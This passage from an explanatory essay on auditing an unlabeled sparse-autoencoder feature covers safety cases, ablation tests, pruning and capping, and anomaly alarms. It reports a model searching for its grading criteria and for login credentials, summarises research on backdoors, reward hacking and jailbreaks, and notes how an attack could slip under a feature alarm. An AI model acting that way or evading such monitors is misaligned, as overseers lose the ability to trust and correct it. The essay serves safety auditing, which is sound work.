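They also discuss the objection that this would replace one kind of fragile evidence with another. A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads, and a developer could train a model to pass the tests. They reply that no single result is decisive, and that agreement between three different methods is harder to fake. This reply is reasonable when all three methods find something, but much weaker when they all find nothing, because testing the wrong conversations could make all three fail together.

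### Reversing the thresholds

All three minimums are for showing that a protective mechanism is present. To clear F, the auditor needs to show that a harmful effect is absent or very small, and simply reversing the thresholds would not show that.

Start with the probe. The auditor could use F's activation as a score for separating hazardous conversations from clean ones, and pass F if its AUROC is close to 0.5. But suppose F fires in 1% of hazardous conversations and in no clean ones. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is

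0.01 + 0.99/2 = 0.505

Every conversation in which feature F fires is hazardous, but F looks almost useless as a detector because any feature this rare will have an AUROC near 0.5, whatever it does. An upper bound on the share of F's firings that precede a declared harm is a much better measure than AUROC.

Reversing the ablation threshold would also be too lenient. If refusal rates vary between test sets with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the threshold is 3 points. If ablating F made the model refuse an extra 2.9% of the dangerous requests on which F fires, F would pass, although it could be causing harm nearly three times as often as its 1% limit allows. An equivalence test with a positive control is safer because the auditor bases the test's limit on the harm.

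An auditor can compare F's effects before and after safety training to learn when an effect appeared. A lack of change is not evidence that F is safe, because models also learn harmful behaviour from their original training text. Anthropic found that many of the destructive or reckless behaviours it studied in Mythos Preview were present before post-training.

### Safety cases and defeaters

Even a well-designed test supports F's claim only if several assumptions hold, such as that the test conversations resemble real ones. A safety case sets out all of these assumptions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

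Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, evidence is a trustworthy fact such as a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. They list mechanistic evidence, which concerns a model's internal workings, as one of seven families of evidence.

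Lee and colleagues also explain why safety cases are harder to write for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants. Engineers design aircraft and plants to a detailed specification, so they can predict how the parts will behave, and the safety case usually stays valid until the design changes. AI developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it.

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of a safety case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend giving outside reviewers the explicit job of finding defeaters, since developers have blind spots about their own systems. The developer can then answer a defeater with new evidence, change the system, or accept a lower level of confidence.

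Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in part of an argument that a model does not make cyberattacks much easier. That part had seven components, all of which had to be true, so 95% confidence in it required about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). A more cautious method, which adds the doubts instead of assuming they are independent, gives almost the same answer, since seven doubts of 0.7% total 4.9%.

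They expect this level of confidence to be very hard to reach, especially for judgments about the future. They also point out that frontier AI has no equivalent of the engineering standards for cars and aircraft software, which specify how much assurance each level of risk requires.

Their paper distinguishes a probability stated within a claim from confidence in the claim. A weather forecaster can say that rain is likely, and separately say how often such forecasts are right. For F, the 1% limit is part of the claim. The 95% confidence attached to it accounts only for the chance of an unlucky sample, not for whether readers recognised the harms they saw.

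If the auditor treats the test's 95% confidence level as a degree of belief, the test alone accounts for all of the 5% doubt that a 95% safety case allows. Reducing the test's doubt to 0.7% would take about 494 clean readings instead of 300, if F were the only feature tested. The extra readings take fairly little work, but the other doubts are harder to reduce.

### A safety case for F

The top-level claim is that when feature F fires in an ordinary conversation, it causes a declared harm at most 1% of the time. Two separate arguments could support this claim, one using readings of what happened after F fired and the other using ablation.

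| Part of the claim | Used by | Evidence | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample resembles the conversations in use | Both | Records of how the auditor drew it | A new coding tool produces conversations unlike any in the sample |
| The model and dictionary are the ones tested | Both | Matching file fingerprints | Further training changed F's effects |
| Readers recognise declared harms | Readings | Their results on planted harms | Readers saw the replies but not the model's actions, so they missed lies about those actions |
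| A declared harm follows at most 1% of firings | Readings | Enough clean readings | Most of the readings came from a few similar conversations |
| The ablation test can detect an effect over the limit | Ablation | A control feature with a known effect | The control's effect was far above the limit |
| Ablating F prevents a harm after at most 1% of firings | Ablation | An upper bound from F's own contexts | F prevents harm in most contexts, and the average hides a few where it causes harm |

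Further training could realistically undermine a claim that a feature is benign. Anthropic compared versions of Mythos Preview and found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training.

Suppose the auditor is 95% confident in each of the six parts, and the doubts are independent. The readings argument needs four parts, so it gives 0.95⁴, or 81%, confidence in the claim. Adding the ablation argument raises this to about 89%, because the claim still has support if one argument fails on a part the other doesn't need. More evidence of these two kinds cannot raise confidence above 0.95², or 90%, because both arguments need the first two parts.

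The gain would be smaller if both arguments contained the same mistake, for instance because the same language model judged the outputs for both. For F, the auditor would probably do best to check the sample against recent conversations before running more ablations.

These percentages are invented, and Barrett and colleagues found that even specialists struggle to quantify such doubts credibly. Auditing games can help by testing the whole procedure on known hazards. The table is useful even without numbers because it lists what has to be true for F to be benign.

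### What developers examine inside their models

The system card for Mythos Preview shows how a leading developer used internal features in April 2026. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and used it to monitor training:

1. It started with a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, evaluation awareness and exploiting flaws in the training reward. An automated system built contrasting pairs of texts to find features for each concept.
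2. It added features that researchers had noticed while studying particular transcripts.
3. It regularly sampled training transcripts and flagged those in which a chosen feature reached the top 1% of its activations on a comparison set.
4. A Claude-based system grouped the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting groups, such as those in which the model was only reading about the concept. People reviewed the most concerning ones.

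This found real problems. In one transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation became active while the model searched the computer for files about how its work would be graded, and it found the grading criteria.

The method is a sensible way to look for known kinds of trouble, but it doesn't assess the features it leaves out. It would include F only if F responded strongly to one of the contrasting pairs or a researcher happened to notice F. Anthropic also chose features for its steering experiments by their interpretations, which an unlabeled feature does not have. Its card for the later Claude Opus 4.7 describes the same kind of monitoring.

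In a steering experiment on a transcript where Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials, both amplifying and suppressing a feature for unsafe and risky code made the search less common. Amplification made the model refuse to continue more often, while suppression led it to pursue its task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased misbehaviour and stronger amplification reduced it. A standard should therefore require steering at several strengths, even for a feature with a clear label.

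Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the same model looks more like a safety case. It sets out a threat model, specific pathways to harm and the evidence about them, including how well the model can keep secrets. Such an argument can support a decision about a whole model without requiring auditors to judge each feature.

Developers can also argue that a model is safe because of the controls around it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, describes work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. Containment, like software that restricts a model's outputs, is evidence about the surrounding system and not about F, though it may make it less important that F is benign.

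### Whether interpretability could become reliable enough

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has much higher hopes for internal evidence. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he describes the goal as a "brain scan" that is highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He compares testing for deception through behaviour alone to asking people whether they are terrorists. He bets strongly that interpretability will reliably diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, and says Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

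Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. The features found would then cover about 3% of them. He also thinks it is too early for governments to mandate such scans, because nobody yet knows what a law should require companies to do.

Nanda (2025) argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is on course to provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed interpretability could do this. He now thinks its supporters rightly see the flaws in behavioural tests but overlook equally serious problems with their own methods, such as superposition and the errors the best tools still make.

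One of his reasons is that a negative is hard to prove. An auditor who finds no deception may have missed it, and it is unclear how much of a model anyone must understand to rule out deception. Understanding 99.9% of F's dictionary would still leave 66 features unexplained, or about 2,400 across 36 layers.

One reader replied that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. Others doubted that this was close to possible. One said that existing explanations accounted for more like 20% to 50% of the small parts of models they covered. Another pointed out that a rebuilt activation can carry information in the exact strengths of its features. If so, even a feature with an accurate label could help carry information that its label doesn't mention, and removing every unlabeled feature would not be enough.

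Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their titles suggest. Nanda later added a note saying that he had set out to refute a stronger claim than the one Amodei made. A scan could detect most problems, as Amodei hopes, and still fall far short of high reliability, which Nanda tentatively defines as something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Nanda also wants to keep interpretability as one of several imperfect defences, since it may catch problems that other methods miss.

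Nanda has the better argument about claims of absence for now, because finding many problems doesn't show how many remain. He is less sure about the longer term, saying that large numbers of advanced AI researchers might make unexpected breakthroughs or inspect every feature in detail. The extra labour would remove the current shortage, but it would not by itself fix the reconstruction error or show that the inspectors could recognise every hazard.

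Progress towards a complete list of features may also slow if fewer researchers pursue it. In the December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained that his team had moved away from trying to understand models completely. The team now prefers work that it can test on current models and connect to a specific safety goal.

The claim about F is much weaker than the guarantee that Nanda doubts anyone can give. An auditor could establish the claim about F without understanding the whole model, but could not use it to show that the model isn't deceptive.

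## Writing the verdict and handling features that cannot be cleared

The auditor now has to write an entry for the hypothetical feature F in the audit report. These are the results so far.

| Test | Result for F | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with 200 hazard directions | Largest cosine 0.04, about what chance would give | The library may not include F's hazard |
| Reading random firings | No declared harm after 300 firings | The sample may lack some kinds of conversation |
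| Ablation | Average effect on the log-odds of a hazardous answer within ±0.1 | F could have large effects in a few contexts |
| Causal paths | No proven bound | F could affect any later token |

They support a verdict like this one:

> At most 1% of F's firings in ordinary conversations like those in the sample cause a declared harm, at 95% confidence for a test of F alone. This verdict applies only to one set of weights and one dictionary, and does not cover prompts written to attack the model.

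The four results don't support "F is benign" or "F plays no part in malware, weapons or deception", because most readers would take those sentences to cover every input, and none of the results covers every input.

The qualifier "for a test of F alone" is also needed because, if F is one of 65,536 features on the auditor's list, stricter tests apply and both the readings and the ablation fall short of them. Meeting the 1% limit then takes about 1,410 clean readings, so a feature that fires less than once in 71,000 tokens cannot meet it with this sample, even if every reading is clean.

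### Three possible verdicts

| Verdict | When the auditor gives it | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared within stated limits | The feature meets every limit, and the same tests detected their positive controls | Leave the feature alone until the clearance expires |
| Unresolved | No test links the feature to a harm, but at least one was too imprecise or covered too little | Collect more data, and cap or monitor the feature meanwhile |
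| Suspicious | Ablating the feature prevents a declared harm in a realistic conversation | Investigate, and remove or cap the feature meanwhile |

F is cleared if somebody asked about F alone, and unresolved at 1% if the auditor is certifying the whole dictionary.

Suppose one of the 300 readings had contained working malware. F would have failed its limit, but the auditor would not yet know whether F was responsible. The auditor would then ablate F in that conversation and generate the reply many times. If the malware became much rarer, F would be suspicious. Otherwise, F would still be unresolved, because another feature might have the same effect.

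### Why the auditor can't multiply the results

Treating the tests as independent can understate the risk that F is hazardous. If the screen, the readings and the ablation each miss 20% of hazardous features, independence would mean that all three miss only 0.2³, or 0.8%. The probability that F is hazardous would then fall from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1.25 million.

But the readings and the ablation use the same conversations. Suppose the sample contains no logs from coding agents, and 15% of hazardous features do harm only there. Both tests miss all of those features. To miss 20% overall, each must also miss about 5.9% of the others, so the share that both miss is

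0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059² = 0.153

If the screen's mistakes are independent of those of the other two tests, 3.1% of hazardous features get past all three, and the probability that F is hazardous is about 1 in 330,000. If the hazard library also lacks the dangers that arise in coding agents, 15% get past all three, and the probability is about 1 in 67,000. One test alone would have given 1 in 50,000, so the other two add very little in this second case.

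Methods that look different can be similar in practice. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) built detectors that flag unusual activity inside a model and compared their performance across tasks and layers. One detector measured how far activations were from the average on trusted data. Its performance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of a detector using nearby trusted examples, and 0.99 with that of one counting dictionary features that never fired on trusted data. The correlation was only 0.60 with a detector using the estimated effects of ablations.

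This suggests that an auditor learns more from measuring effects than from examining the same activations in another way. But simply combining the two kinds of detector did not improve the results. For F, a fresh sample of conversations would probably be more useful than a fourth test on the old sample.

### What would void the clearance

A new use of the model is the simplest case. If the operator turns a chat model into a coding agent, F will fire in conversations unlike any in the sample, and the auditor needs new readings and ablations from those conversations.

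A new dictionary doesn't make the old verdict false, because the model hasn't changed and the auditor can still compute F from its old read and write directions. But the new dictionary's features have no verdicts yet, and there may be no counterpart of F among them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that only 30% of the features were shared.

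Other studies found more overlap. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the others. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) compared three dictionaries at each of three sparsity settings on a small model. With 64 active features per token, 64% of features had a match in both other dictionaries. With 256, only 3% did, partly because most features in those dictionaries hardly ever fired.

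F is rare, so it may be less likely than most features to reappear. In the GPT-2 study, the features that almost never reappeared fired less than half as often as those that almost always reappeared. Removing these rarer features did little damage to the model's predictions, which is mildly reassuring about average behaviour but is weak evidence about rare harms. As a group, the rarer features covered much the same part of the activation space in every dictionary. F's contribution may therefore be split among several new features, in which case the auditor can't transfer F's verdict to any one of them.

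Lim and colleagues can predict from a single dictionary which features are stable, with an AUROC of 0.869. The best single predictor is how close a feature's write direction is to its ten nearest neighbours. Features in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones, contrary to what they expected. Measuring this closeness for F would take little compute, but they left out features that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, and F would fire about 16 times. If F does have a close match in a new dictionary, the auditor should check that both fire on the same tokens, as matched features usually did in their tests, and then repeat the ablation.

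Further training of the model is more serious because it can change what F does. The evidence on how much features change is mixed:

- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied a fixed dictionary throughout training. The overlap between the active features and the original ones fell from 100% to 72%, while the share of unexplained variance barely changed, from 0.521 to 0.539. An auditor who checked only the reconstruction would have missed most of the change.
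- *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that most features were shared between a model and its further-trained versions.
- *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that training a model on mathematics mainly changed a small subset of features. Zeroing those features quickly damaged its mathematical ability, while zeroing random ones did not.
- *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) repeatedly trained models on their own output. Old dictionaries fitted the later models progressively worse. Updating the dictionaries mostly restored the reconstruction, but did not always restore the usefulness of individual features.

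These results are compatible if training changes a minority of features and leaves the rest recognisable. None of them shows what happens to a feature as rare as F. *SAEPO* (2026), for example, reports substantial overlap after reinforcement learning, but only among the 1,000 features that fire most often. Even if F kept the same directions and fired on the same text, changes in later layers could alter its effect. The safest rule is to void the clearance after any further training until the auditor has repeated the ablation and the readings on the new weights.

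### Removing the feature

If F remains unresolved, the operator can set its activation to zero whenever it fires. This directly changes only one token in 83,000, and the ablation test showed that the average effect is small, so removing F would achieve little in conversations like those in the sample. Removal might prevent harm in unusual conversations, but it would cause harm if F helps the model refuse there.

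Researchers have studied removal mostly as a defence against backdoors. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, proposed a method that doesn't require anyone to know the trigger:

1. The defender runs the network on clean inputs and records each neuron's average activation in a late layer.
2. The defender removes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs falls below a chosen level.
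3. The defender trains the remaining network briefly on clean data.

A backdoor often uses neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. Brief training alone leaves those neurons unchanged because clean data doesn't activate them. The table shows how often the backdoor still worked in three image and speech networks.

| Network | No defence | Removal alone | Training alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
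| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

Using both steps reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. However, the backdoors failed only after the defender had removed 68% to 82% of the neurons in the layer, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when they have removed enough. Liu and colleagues also built an attack that put the backdoor in neurons that clean inputs use. Against that attack, getting the same protection from removal alone reduced the speech network's accuracy by 55%.

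Later tests were less encouraging. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) compared 16 defences in 288 attack scenarios. None of the newer removal methods had better median results than fine-pruning, but fine-pruning sometimes failed badly, and a defender can't tell when it has. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026), no removal threshold worked, because the attacks weakened only when the object detector stopped working.

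Results on language models vary just as much. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) found that fine-pruning sharply reduced attacks on code-completion models without making the models less useful, but it needed 3 gigabytes of clean data. In *Lethe* (2025), fine-pruning cut the success rates of three attacks on an emotion classifier from 60–75% to 26–43%, but ordinary fine-tuning did better against all three.

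*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested pruning on backdoored language models. Removing half of the attention heads or MLP layers cut the success rate of a backdoor that disabled refusals from about 21% to 10% or 7%. The models kept about 75% of their score on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. A backdoor that made replies negative was harder to remove. Its success rate fell from 46% to 26% at 50% pruning, with a similar proportional loss on MMLU, but rose to 61–81% at 90% pruning, where the MMLU score fell to chance.

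Fine-pruning would not automatically remove F, because F fires on clean text. A cut-off high enough to include F would also remove every rarer feature. Heavy pruning can invalidate the clearances of the remaining features too. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), removing half of a small Gemma model's weights raised the variance left unexplained by its old dictionary from 1.1% to 2.4% with a careful method, and to 7.7% with a cruder one. Removing F alone would change the model far less, but the operator should still repeat the tests on features that often fire with F or soon after it.

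### Capping its activation

A cap leaves F alone up to a limit τ and removes only the excess:

x′ = x − max(0, f(x) − τ) w

Suppose the highest of F's 1,200 recorded activations is 8, and the operator sets τ to 8. If F later reaches 20, the cap subtracts 12w, which brings F back down to 8. The cap doesn't change any of the recorded firings, so the earlier test results still apply to them.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) caps a model's activations along chosen directions in the same way, and contrasts this with ordinary steering, which shifts every token by the same amount. A lower cap has a stronger effect but changes more tokens. The choice of direction also matters. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), capping along a less suitable direction prevented fewer harmful replies to jailbreaks and damaged the models' abilities more.

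In both papers, researchers capped directions that had been chosen for a known purpose. With F, nobody knows whether harm would come from strong activations. If a weak activation in the wrong context is enough to cause harm, a cap at 8 won't prevent it.

### Raising an alarm outside the recorded range

The operator can instead let F fire and send unusual cases for review. This is a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags unusual internal activity without explaining it.

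Johnston and colleagues tested the general approach on models they had trained to answer correctly for some named characters and to use a faulty rule for others. They trained most of their detectors only on easy questions with correct answers, then tested whether these could recognise the faulty rule on harder questions with new names. The average AUROC was 0.86 to 0.97 on arithmetic, but about 0.5, no better than guessing, on sentiment judgments. The detector most like an alarm on unlabeled features, which counted dictionary features that never fired on trusted data, averaged 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think the approach may be useful when stakes are low, but needs to improve before anyone relies on it when stakes are high.

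Even an ordinary feature would set off many alarms. If future firings are like the recorded ones, each has a 1 in 1,201 chance, just under 0.1%, of being stronger than all 1,200 in the sample. F fires 12 million times a day in the hypothetical service, so an alarm on 0.1% of firings would mean 12,000 reviews a day. At a minute each, that is full-time work for 25 people. Applying the same rule to every feature in the dictionary, with 50 active on each token, would produce 50 billion alarms a day.

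Almost all of F's alarms would be false. If one firing in a million were hazardous and the alarm caught half of those, reviewers would find six real cases among the 12,000 alarms. The alarm would also miss an attack that suppressed F or kept its activation within the normal range.

To reduce reviews to 120 a day, the operator needs a threshold that only one firing in 100,000 exceeds. Estimating that threshold takes at least 100,000 firings, which the service would produce in about 12 minutes. But nobody would have read those firings, and if some of the strongest were hazardous, the new threshold could be too high to catch similar ones.

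A less demanding option is to cap F at 8, record every firing that would have gone higher, and read a random 100 of them each day. If three days of samples contained no firing that preceded a declared harm, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of these firings do. That would still allow up to 120 hazardous firings a day.
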